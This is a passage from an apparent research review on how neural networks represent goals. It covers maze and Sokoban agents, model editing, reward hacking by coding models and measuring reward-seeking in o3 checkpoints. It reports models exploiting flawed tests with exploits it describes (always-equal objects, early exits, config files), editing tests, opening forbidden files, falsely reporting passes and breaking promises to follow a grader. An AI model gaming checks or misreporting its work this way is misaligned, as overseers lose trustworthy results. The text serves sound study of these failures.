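The analysis also included a test of a channel that pushes the agent to move up. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, setting this channel to zero raised the share of runs that reached the cheese from 40% to 52%. This shows that the channel affects the agent's moves. It is weaker evidence that the channel encodes a preference for the corner, because moving up rarely helps when the cheese is at the bottom. In mazes where the cheese is above the agent and the corner is to its right, setting the channel to zero should make the agent reach the cheese less often.

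### A planner in Sokoban

The maze experiments don't explain how the network turns a target into a route. But *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the computation that builds the plan in a Sokoban network of the kind from which probes could decode planned moves.

The network has three recurrent layers, which keep information from one step to the next, with 96 channels in total. The researchers identified 59 of these as "path channels". For example, a high activation at some square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will later move right. The network builds its plan as follows:

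1. Filters start short path segments at the boxes, at the character and at the target squares.
2. Other filters extend these segments square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Obstacles add negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

To test the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute their activations from the current image. The solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with only 10.5% when they did this to the other 37 channels. To compare groups of equal size, they also tested random sets of 37 path channels, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%. When they edited the path channels for boxes and the character to favor a different move, the agent made that move 88.1%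 of the time. For the character's own movements, editing the channels worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for editing along a probe's direction. They explain that the probes also relied on channels that correlate with the plan but don't cause it.

It is less clear whether the network contains a goal as well as a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations in the path channels work like an internal value function and that the network is a mesa-optimizer. They also find that these values differ from the training reward: the agent lost 0.1 reward for each step in training, but the path activations don't reflect how long a plan is. The network usually chooses shorter paths because they connect to the target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

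There is strong evidence that the network searches, but weaker evidence for an objective that ranks the results. The preference for short paths comes from the timing of the search, not from a score. The closest thing to a representation of the goal "boxes on targets" may be the filters in the weights that start paths at targets. Eight other channels mostly mark the positions of targets. One could add a false target to these channels and see whether the agent pushes a box there, as the mouse goes to cheese that doesn't exist. Tracing the plan in ordinary levels can't show whether the network pursues the targets or a proxy that coincides with them.

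### Edits that work in the wrong place

It seems natural to assume that the best place to edit a piece of information is where the network stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They first scrambled the subject of a sentence such as "Paris is located in" so that the model lost the answer. Then they restored the original activations $v$ at one place and measured how much of the answer's probability returned:

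$$\text{tracing effect}=p(\text{answer}\mid\text{scrambled subject},v)-p(\text{answer}\mid\text{scrambled subject}).$$

Separately, they edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer. If the assumption were right, edits should work best at layers with a large tracing effect. But at the layer that researchers usually edit, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Even in a version of the editing task designed to resemble tracing, the tracing effect explained only about 3% more of the variation.

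Hase and colleagues argue that tracing still shows where the network carries a fact, but that this can be a different place from where editing can override it.

A successful edit at one location also does not by itself show that the edited property is located there. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to find the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Simple steering at these heads made the model more truthful than steering at random heads did, which suggested that truthfulness was located there. But when the researchers optimized the edits, random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones. They also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and at five of them, an optimized edit to that head alone was as effective as tuning the whole model.

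An edit therefore needs to be compared with edits at random locations that get the same amount of optimization. Success is also stronger evidence when the researchers had little freedom in choosing the edit. The maze edit does fairly well by this standard, because it changed one number whose position on the grid predicted where the mouse should go, and the researchers tuned only the edit's strength. Patching the eleven channels involved no tuning. A more direct control would make an equally strong edit in channels that don't track the cheese.

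### The right behavior through an unnatural route

An intervention can also produce the expected behavior in a way that the network never uses by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, constructed a small example. A network chooses class A if any of three hidden units is active. The third unit computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4),$$

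where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Real examples of class A are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and real examples of class B are $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. The third unit is silent for all four. The difference between the class averages is $(0.5,0.5,0,-0.5)$. Adding it to the first class B example gives $(0.5,0.5,1,-0.5)$, and the network now answers A, as a researcher would hope. But it does so only because the third unit has a value of 0.5, while the two units that normally detect class A stay silent.

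Copying activations from a real run reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Suppose natural activations fill a disk of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of $(r,0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the disk even though each coordinate comes from a natural activation. The eleven patched channels in the maze network could also form an unnatural combination with the other 117. Setting an activation to +5.5 may be riskier still, because the researchers picked that value for its effect on the mouse.

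Measuring how far the edited activations are from natural ones can fail to detect the problem. To test this approach, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. The pathways were inactive on all normal test prompts, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance, because interventions that succeeded through a hidden pathway tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than genuine successes did.

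Liu and Chen's own test looks at later layers instead. They record each neuron's range in natural runs that give the same answer, then repeat the intervention while forcing every later neuron to stay within its range. If $m$ is the model's margin in favor of its answer after the edit and $m_{\text{clamped}}$ is the margin that remains after this clamping, the score is

$$\frac{\max(0,\,m-m_{\text{clamped}})}{\text{typical natural margin}}.$$

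A high score means the answer depended on abnormal activity. When the hidden pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges, the test ranked a false success above a genuine one 82–100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was abnormal.

In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions scored above 1. This is reassuring about ordinary patching, but the same threshold caught at most 2.6% of the false successes that involved only abnormal combinations. Optimized edits are riskier. In the pronoun task, when the planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, an edit trained on the altered model relied mainly on those pathways for 81–100% of its successes.

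An edit that works through a route the network doesn't normally use can still show that someone can control the mouse, but not that the mouse normally uses the edited information to find cheese. To test the route in the maze network, one could record the later layers' activity with real cheese at the target, then repeat the +5.5 edit while keeping those layers within the recorded ranges. If the mouse still went to the target, the edit would be more likely to have used the network's normal route.

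It also helps to use several kinds of intervention. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of corrupting an input can lead to different conclusions about the same model. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess-playing model, therefore applies six interventions of increasing severity to the same activations.

### Hidden copies

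Redundancy causes the opposite error, making a real cause seem unimportant. When the maze researchers set channel 55 to zero, the mouse became slightly but reliably less inclined to seek cheese. Someone who tested only this channel might conclude that the network hardly uses the cheese's location, although ten other channels also track it. The same problem may explain why patching a single layer of gpt-oss-20b never changed its move in the text mazes. Later parts of a network can also compensate for damage, so a component may matter in normal runs even if removing it has little effect.

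Researchers can look for hidden copies of a goal representation by ablating groups of components, or by restoring components one at a time in a corrupted run. They can also compare the effect of editing the representation with the effect of making the corresponding change to the input, as the maze researchers did by moving the real cheese.

Editing more components is more likely to disrupt the network or push it into unnatural states. Editing random groups of the same number of components provides a baseline for this disruption. If removing every known cheese channel made the mouse ignore cheese but still run competently to the corner, and removing random groups of channels did not have this effect, that would be good evidence that the mouse relies on the cheese channels to pursue cheese.

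## A coding model that represents both the task and its flawed tests

Unlike the maze network, a language model can at least answer questions about whether it recognizes the intended objective. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organization METR reported that several models had earned high scores by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program instead searched the running grading code for the correct answer, returned that, and disabled a step needed to measure the running time. When METR asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted. On the one task where METR added instructions not to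 cheat, the instructions made almost no difference.

Newer models answer less consistently. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models did not always acknowledge attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Even an accurate answer afterward doesn't show whether the model knew it was cheating while it wrote the hack, or explain how training produced a model that knowingly cheats.

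In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) followed a model from its first honest solutions to routine hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on programming-contest problems. The reward $R$ was the fraction of tests that its program passed, but the test suite was incomplete and had three loopholes. A program could exploit them by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, exiting before the tests finished, or adding a settings file that changes how the tests run. The model saw only the problem statement, not the tests or the loopholes.

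The researchers held back a complete test suite from training and used it to compute a second score, $R^*$. The training signal is $R$, while $R^*$ measures success at the intended objective of solving the problem. A solution counts as a hack if $R\ge0.8$ and $R^*<0.1$.

The pass rate on the incomplete suite rose to 0.86. On the complete suite, it peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while hacks grew to nearly 65% of solutions.

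### Measuring what the model knows about its tests

A model could learn to hack the tests without understanding them, simply because training rewarded a certain kind of program. Beigi and colleagues therefore measured three abilities: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and finding the gap that lets a wrong solution pass.

They measured each in three ways. First, two other language models read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before its solution, and scored each ability from 0 to 5. Second, the researchers showed saved copies of the model a fixed set of problems with solutions and asked one question per ability, without revealing any test results. The same two judges scored the answers. Third, they recorded the model's activations at the last token of each question, before it began to answer. For each ability, they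 computed a direction

$$v=\text{mean}(h\mid\text{score}\ge4)-\text{mean}(h\mid\text{score}\le1),$$

where $h$ is the vector of activations and the score is the judges' rating of the answer that followed. They computed the directions once, from the model at step 200, and then applied them to every saved copy.

| Ability | Question about a given solution | Step at which the answers crossed the threshold | AUROC of the direction |
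|---|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | Does it solve the task? | 27 | 0.86 |
| Predicting the tests | Would a limited evaluator accept it? | 47 | 0.90 |
| Finding the gap | How could it pass and still fail the task? | 103 | 0.85 |

AUROC is the probability that a random high-scoring example lies further along the direction than a random example from the rest, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers tested the directions on a type of exploit they had left out, the AUROCs were still 0.82, 0.86 and 0.81. With shuffled labels, they were near chance.

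About a third of the exploit mechanisms that the model could describe when asked were missing from its chain of thought. The activations often reflected the abilities in these cases too, so the directions capture more than what the model had already written.

### From a mistaken hack to an acknowledged one

One of the problems asked for a sorted list. At step 20 of training, the model sorted it. At step 40, it returned an object that counts as equal to anything, and reasoned as if this were a correct solution. At step 80, it submitted the same hack but wrote that it wasn't sure this counted. By step 140, it wrote that this was not solving the problem, and added, "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit."

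The step-40 and step-140 programs use the same trick, and both test suites score them the same way. At step 40, the model seems to have an incorrect representation of what counts as solving the problem. By step 140, it represents the intended task correctly but doesn't pursue it, and its stated reason for submitting the program is a competing goal, passing the tests.

The change appeared across a fixed set of hacks. At step 40, the model treated 82% of them as correct solutions and acknowledged that 11% were incorrect. These figures were 53% and 34% at step 80, and 14% and 74% by step 200. Every saved copy of the model was shown the same hacks, so the 74% measures how the model judges hacks it is given, not the share of its own hacks that it submitted knowingly.

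The model probably still had the skill to solve the problems, so inability is unlikely to explain all of the hacking. Late in training, its accuracy was 0.61 on a coding test without the flawed evaluator, compared with 0.12 on the complete suite. Unless that test was much easier, the model was hacking some problems it could have solved, which counts against a simple knowing-doing gap.

Beigi and colleagues call the three abilities a precursor of reward hacking because all three crossed their threshold before hacking became common at about step 164. But the model submitted a hack at step 40, well before it could usually explain how hacks work. It may have found the hack by chance, received reward for it, and only then learned why it worked.

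They do help predict what comes next. Let the gap score be the share of a fixed set of $n$ hacks for which the model's answers score at least 4 on all three abilities,

$$\Phi=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1[C_i\ge4,\;P_i\ge4,\;E_i\ge4],$$

where $C$, $P$ and $E$ are the scores for correctness, prediction and exploit. Saved copies that hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high gap score were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later. Copies that already hacked 15–30% of the time but had a low gap score reached only 25%.

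Agents in other studies also differ in how much they recognize about their shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (2026) examined 681 runs in which agents took an illegitimate shortcut in a machine learning task. In 59.3% of the runs, the agent identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. But it expressed doubt about validity in only about 17% of all runs, and in the other 42.7% it presented the shortcut as a successful strategy. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), nearly every cheating agent knew what it was doing, but only 34% called their own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. Naming a trick is weaker evidence that an agent knows the intended objective without pursuing it than naming the trick and disavowing it, as the coding model did at step 140.

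Models sometimes acknowledge that they shouldn't cheat just before they do. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to design a protein so that a manager could assess the model's abilities. After seven of its designs were rejected, the model found a colleague's submission. According to a summary of its reasoning, it thought it shouldn't look at or copy this work, but its next action was to read the file. Across ten kinds of task, nine newer agents had overall cheating rates ranging from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

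### Removing the directions

High decoding accuracy alone would not show that the coding model uses these directions. In a student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles and found a direction that predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.98. But steering along it changed the model's accuracy no more than steering in a random direction did.

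Beigi and colleagues therefore removed all three directions from the activations. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions or directions built from shuffled labels. Accuracy on the coding test without the flawed evaluator fell only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.59. When they instead removed a direction that tracked coding success, accuracy fell to 0.44, so the drop in hacking does not seem to come from general damage to the model's coding ability.

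But removing the three directions also increased ordinary failures, meaning programs that fail even the incomplete suite, and reduced the number of honest programs that pass the incomplete suite but only part of the complete one. If the edit had removed only a motive to exploit the tests, we would expect many of the lost hacks to become honest solutions. Some may have become failed hacks because the edit removed the model's knowledge of how to exploit the tests but not its aim of doing so. Reading the failed programs could help distinguish these explanations. A botched attempt to redefine equality would suggest lost knowledge, while an honest algorithm with a bug would suggest a changed aim. Beigi and colleagues take the result as evidence that the directions are involved in behavior that depends on the evaluator, not as a way to stop hacking without side effects.

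### Switching to the correct reward

The most informative experiment for comparing the model's representation of the task with the goal that drove its behavior began at step 180, when the model was hacking 40% of the time. The researchers continued training copies of the model with different rewards, without telling the copies that anything had changed.

| Reward after step 180 | Gap score | Hack rate |
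|---|---|---|
| None yet (starting point) | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| The same incomplete suite | 0.78 | near 0.65 |
| The complete suite | about 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Random numbers | about 0.15 | 0.04–0.07 |

Under the complete test suite, which rewards the intended objective, hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%. Fully correct solutions recovered toward 49%. But the gap score hardly changed, and the model could still recognize a hack, predict that the incomplete tests would accept it, and explain why.

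A researcher could not use the gap score alone to distinguish the copy that hacked most of the time from the one that almost never did. In these experiments, only models with high gap scores hacked frequently. A model with 1.5 billion parameters that went through the same flawed training had a gap score of 0.10 and hacked 8% of the time. But Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had the highest gap score of the models compared, 0.82, hacked only 48% of the time, less than the other instruction-tuned models. Detecting the gap may be necessary for sustained hacking in this setting, but the ability to detect it does not imply a motive to exploit it. A good test engineer would also score highly, because finding such gaps is part of the job.

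The switch also leaves the new driving goal uncertain. Training may have replaced "pass the tests" with "solve the problem", or the model may still aim to pass whatever tests it is given, which now requires solving the problem. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require an experiment on the model's beliefs about its grader.

In other copies, the researchers closed two of the three loopholes. Hacking moved to the open one, which accounted for 85–91% of the remaining hacks. Training was still changing the model's parameters during this shift. By Kenton and colleagues' criterion, the adaptation therefore belongs to the training process, even though it looks like flexible pursuit of reward, and is not evidence that a finished model would look for a new loophole by itself.

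When the researchers trained a copy on the complete suite for 80 steps and then switched back to the incomplete one, hacking became common again after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Beigi and colleagues connect this to the persistent gap score. A simpler explanation is that the model still produced hacks 3% of the time, so training immediately had examples to reinforce. The copy trained on random rewards could serve as a control, because it hacked about as rarely but had a much lower gap score. If retained knowledge speeds up the return to hacking, this copy should return to it more slowly when trained on the incomplete suite again.

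### What the gap score measures

The 0.73 comes from the model's answers to questions, not directly from its activations, so the wording of the questions matters. To measure whether the model can predict the tests, the researchers asked whether "a limited proxy evaluator" would accept the solution, and gave an incomplete set of tests as an example, which hints that there is something to exploit. The hint was the same throughout training, so it can't by itself explain the rising scores, but the model may have become more inclined to respond to it, not just better at understanding the tests.

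The fall under random rewards fits this possibility. Seventy steps of training on random rewards are unlikely to have erased the model's understanding of how a program can redefine equality. They may instead have made the model less likely to mention exploits, or worse at answering in general.

For the correctness score, the judges rated how clear and well supported the model's assessment was, not whether it was right, so a confident, detailed argument that a hack solves the problem could score highly. This probably happened, since the correctness score crossed its threshold at step 27, while at step 40 the model still treated 82% of the hacks as correct. The combined gap score is less vulnerable because it also requires a specific account of how the solution could pass the tests while failing the task. The 74% figure is better evidence that the model recognized failure, because it counts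 what the model concluded.

The directions in the activations have the same limits, because their labels came from the same ratings. They predict the model's answer, even when that answer is confidently wrong. The activations were also recorded while the model was assessing someone else's solution, so decoding them doesn't show that it makes the same assessment while writing its own. The removal experiment partly addresses this problem, since it changed what the model wrote. A more direct test would be to record the activations just before the model commits to a hack and compare them with those from runs in which it solves the same problem honestly.

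### Changing the behavior while the knowledge stays

If knowledge of the gap doesn't determine whether a model hacks, an internal state that tracks how badly a task is going might. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Breaking Bad*. They derived a direction for this state from stories in which everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering lost data, went well or badly. None of the stories involved hacking. They then gave Qwen3.6-27B a coding task with contradictory tests and told it not to change the tests. The model cheated in 97% of runs, typically by editing a test.

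Subtracting a moderate amount of the direction lowered the cheating rate to 39%. In the runs without cheating, 99% of the model's replies to a rejection pointed out the contradiction. The model still represented that honest success was impossible, but it kept submitting honest fixes for longer. Subtracting twice as much ended the cheating. In 13 of 20 runs, however, the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed, and only 10% of its replies noted the contradiction. The stronger edit worked by impairing the model's representation of the tests, although it would look better if judged by behavior alone.

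The moderate result is not necessarily evidence of a rival goal. Two models could have the same aims and understanding of the tests, but one could hack more because it gives up on honest fixes sooner. The edit was also about ten times as large as the natural rise before a hack, and its effect was not entirely specific, since subtracting a direction for nostalgia also lowered cheating, to 83%. The pattern varied between models too. In GPT-OSS-20B, the state was equally high in runs that failed honestly, and in Gemma-4-31B, steering had no effect on a second task where it was unclear whether the shortcut was forbidden.

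Training can also suppress a hack without removing its representation. In an experiment from *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-9B had to build an arithmetic expression that reached a target number. The prompt gave an interval containing the target, and the exact number was in a file the model was told not to open. The target was always the lowest number in the interval, so the model could also learn to solve the puzzles honestly. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of runs in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

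Fel and colleagues then scored each run along an internal direction associated with prohibited actions and subtracted this score from the reward. The model almost stopped opening the file, and honest solutions rose to 96–98%. The effect carried over to chess puzzles that the model had not trained on and that included a similar forbidden file. The model opened the chess file in 99% of runs after ordinary training on the arithmetic task, but in at most 0.4% after training with the penalty.

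Newly trained probes could still distinguish prohibited from permitted actions with 97–98% accuracy. The original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% when training could directly change the activations to lower the probe's score, and was 87–90% in the other versions. So if a monitor stops detecting forbidden actions after training against it, the representation may have moved rather than disappeared.

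### When the hack is visible in the output

Probes add little to detection when the output already reveals the hack. If a model copies a wrong number from the prompt because the grader accepts it, comparing the model's answer with that number catches every case. Beigi and colleagues' three loopholes all leave traces in the program, and the complete test suite exposes the failures.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small models rewrite the function that tested their programs. They used pairs of sentences unrelated to coding to build an internal "shortcut" direction, which separated hacking runs from other runs with an AUROC of 0.97. Directions for style, such as formality, scored between 0.51 and 0.57. During training, multiplying the reward by a factor that was lower for runs with high shortcut scores cut one model's hack rate from 99.9% to 24.9%. Subtracting a penalty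 based on the score cut it only to 64.8%, and a penalty from another language model that read the output cut it to 31.6%. For the second model, the three methods left hack rates of 15.1%, 47.8% and 23.6%. In both models, multiplying by the factor worked slightly better than reading the output, and subtracting the score-based penalty worked worse.

Wu and Tang also found that the shortcut direction tracked hacking more closely than directions for deception or awareness of being evaluated. They suggest that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking rather than as deliberate or evaluator-aware strategy. Their example sentences make that interpretation hard to support. One describes closing support tickets without fixing the problems because the metric counts closures. A direction built from such sentences could represent a deliberate plan to exploit a metric, much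 like the knowledge that Beigi and colleagues measured.

An internal signal might still help if it appears before the visible hack. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) used a classifier to measure such a signal at every token as a model wrote. The signal was strongest early in the reasoning in a Llama model, but grew toward the end in a Qwen model. However, the classifier was trained to distinguish a model tuned on examples of hacking from one tuned on ordinary instructions. It may therefore partly detect differences in style, and a high early score doesn't show that the model has already decided to hack.

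Visible hacks can also be hard to train away. Fel and colleagues tried discarding every attempt in which the model opened the forbidden file, which is easy to check, but this prevented the hack in only one of three training runs. The penalty based on internal activations worked better. However, discarding an attempt doesn't directly discourage what the model did in it, so a fairer comparison would be with a fixed penalty whenever the model opens the file.

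## Changing what a model believes is rewarded

The coding model that Beigi and colleagues switched to the complete test suite may still have been aiming to pass whatever tests it faced. Changing what the model believes the tests reward could settle this. It should then write different programs if it aims to pass the tests, and the same programs if it aims to solve the user's problem.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, builds a measurement on this idea. It calls a model reward-seeking to the degree that the model represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. The grader is whatever process scores or checks the outputs, such as a reward model in training, the scoring program of a test, or a monitor after release. Reward-seeking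 in this sense is the causal effect of the model's belief about the grader, measured by how much the behavior changes when that belief changes.

Earning a lot of reward doesn't make a model reward-seeking. The CoinRun agent did well in training, presumably without any notion of a grader. A coding model could skip difficult tests out of habit, which would be reward hacking without reward-seeking. A reward-seeker with a good grader, on the other hand, may never hack anything. A model may also be reward-seeking on programming tasks but not in ordinary chat, so a measurement applies only to the kind of task it was made on.

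Sometimes the chain of thought makes reward-seeking obvious. The researchers asked a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a copy saved late in training) for a random odd number, and attached metadata describing a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4. But a model can act on such beliefs without writing about them. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of runs and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

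### Stating the belief in the prompt

The easiest way to change a model's belief is to put the new information in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues tried this with simple programming tasks, telling the models that the grader prefers one coding style and the user another. Unless they were also told to think about these preferences, the models often ignored them and just wrote the code. Some models also recognized the conflict as a test. In one run, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and wrote the code in the user's style.

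Both an early and a late o3 checkpoint shifted toward the grader's stated preference, but the late one shifted no more than the early one, and on many comparisons it shifted less. Højmark and colleagues conclude that prompts can be used to detect reward-seeking but not to rank checkpoints by it. They argue this partly because the ranking contradicts both their expectation that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking and the results of their other method. That part of the argument is not very convincing, because the prompt method had correctly identified which party a model favored in a check where they instructed the model to please that party above all others.

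Their better reasons are that the late checkpoint reasoned more about whether it was being tested and was generally less responsive to instructions in prompts, which would reduce its shift whatever its goals. These differences make the prompt results hard to interpret, but they don't show that the other method ranks the checkpoints correctly.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The other method is to train the belief into the model with synthetic documents, so that the test prompt doesn't have to mention it. One comparison works like this:

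1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. They describe another in which OpenAI's leadership insists on for-loops, which do the same job in several lines.
2. A language model extracts facts from each description and expands them into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers.
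3. The researchers train a copy of the model under study on both sets of documents, about 20 million tokens in total.
4. They train another copy on the reverse, with a grader that rewards loops and a leadership that wants comprehensions.
5. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each one uses comprehensions.

The documents describe only what each party rewards or prefers, not how AI models respond. If they described the responses too, a copy could simply imitate those models.

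Let $f$ be the use of comprehensions and $\neg f$ the use of loops, and let $G$ be the grader and $D$ the developer. The measure is

$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

The first term is the rate of comprehensions in the copy that believes the grader wants them, and the second is the rate in the copy that believes the developer wants them. A positive gap means the model follows what it believes the grader wants over what it believes the developer wants.

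The invented rates below show the problem with training only one copy to believe that the grader rewards comprehensions and checking whether it uses them more. Each of the three imaginary models uses comprehensions 50% of the time before training.

| Imaginary model | Told only that the grader wants comprehensions | Grader wants comprehensions, developer wants loops | Grader wants loops, developer wants comprehensions | Gap in points |
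|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleases the grader | 80% | 80% | 25% | +55 |
| Pleases the developer | 80% | 30% | 75% | −45 |
| Uses comprehensions because it has just read so much about them | 80% | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The model that pleases the developer also rises to 80% in the simple version, because it infers that the developer wants what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer, and it ruined their early experiments. In one, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that leadership would want to comply with the law, so it used comprehensions. The shift was about the same size whichever party the documents described.

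Setting the grader against the developer removes this inference, because the documents now state what the developer wants. But one copy trained on the conflict still isn't enough. In the table, the model that has merely read a lot about comprehensions uses them 70% of the time, up from 50%, and would look like a mild reward-seeker. The reversed copy is needed to show that its use of comprehensions doesn't depend on who wants them.

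Højmark and colleagues also used two other style choices, single or double quotation marks and two ways of handling errors. Besides the grader and OpenAI's leadership, the parties were the users of language models and the fictional EU law, which served as a control because it should matter little to a coding model. To combine different tasks and styles, they usually report the gap in log-odds:

$$\Delta_f=\operatorname{logit}\,\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\operatorname{logit}\,\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f),\qquad \operatorname{logit}p=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

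This gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, where a rate has little room to move. A rise from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by 11, while a rise from 50% to 59% multiplies them by only 1.4.

### Models with a known favorite

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favored the party each version was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader, for instance, had a gap of 81 points when the grader and the users disagreed about comprehensions.

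On three other kinds of programming task, the method still identified the models that pleased the grader and the leadership. But the gap for the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader, so someone who knew only these gaps would have misidentified its goal. Unmodified gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader, and the method correctly showed that training moved the gap toward the users on all four kinds of task.

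Højmark and colleagues blame the model rather than the method, partly because this model learned its role less well than the other two. When asked what it optimizes for, it named the users 82% of the time, while the others named their targets 99% and 94% of the time. But its behavior doesn't fit this explanation. In new situations where the three parties disagreed, it sided with the users in 72% of runs, while the others sided with their targets in 67% and 70%. A better explanation may be that the original model tended to favor the grader and had earlier been trained to rank OpenAI's policies above users' requests.

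These models were also easy cases for the method because they had learned from examples in which the model found out what each party wanted, reasoned about pleasing one of them and acted accordingly. That is almost exactly what the method tests for. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that this training may have taught the models surface patterns rather than deep preferences.

Two models from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, provide a more independent check. Redwood trained them by reinforcement learning on programming tasks with unit tests, and both learned to tamper with the tests. The gap for comprehensions, averaged over the three parties set against the grader, rose from 33 points in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b to 86 in Redwood's version. In Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed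 the training more deeply.

The synthetic documents never mentioned tampering with tests, so a habit of tampering wouldn't by itself explain why the models were more influenced by a grader's preferred style of loop. The gpt-oss-120b hacker behaved as if it was looking for graders everywhere. In one set of questions about which coding style users prefer, it gave no usable answer 24% of the time, typically trying instead to look up the answer in a nonexistent source, such as a code repository. Still, nobody knows how reward-seeking these two models are, so their results can't confirm the size of the gap.

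### A training run of o3

Højmark and colleagues then measured four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused o3 training run with no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 kinds of programming task.

The average gap in favor of the grader across tasks grew from the early to the late checkpoint, whether the opposing party was the users, the leadership or EU law. The estimated probability of an increase was 1.000 for all three pairs. Pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. The result was less consistent for individual tasks. On programming tasks with an ethical dilemma, the probability that the gap between the grader and the users had grown was only 17%.

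The small changes in the other pairs suggest that training made the grader in particular more influential. But the same pattern could appear without any change in the model's preferences. If o3 had always slightly favored the grader and had no preference among the other parties, the grader's gaps would grow and the others would stay near zero as later checkpoints got better at using what they had read.

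Later checkpoints mentioned the documents' contents more often in their reasoning. To correct for this, the researchers kept only runs in which the model correctly recalled a preference from the documents. The gaps in the grader's favor still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs on each of the ten tasks they added to their original four. Growing attention to the grader is the more likely explanation, but the evidence against better recall is weak.

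It is also unclear how often the model knowingly went against the developer. When asked directly, the checkpoints could usually state what both parties wanted, but their reasoning while programming mentioned almost only the grader's preferences. If the model never considered the leadership's preference about quotation marks, then it did not decide to override the leadership when it followed the grader. That would look more like a knowing-doing gap than motivational divergence.

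### Honesty that depends on the believed reward

The conflict is harder to overlook when it concerns honesty. For this experiment, the documents described situations where a rule blocks a task. In one version, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership demands completing the task at all costs.

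The model then had to write a program using a restricted editing tool. To get access to the tool, it had to promise a supervisor never to use it, so it could finish the task only by breaking its promise.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
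| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

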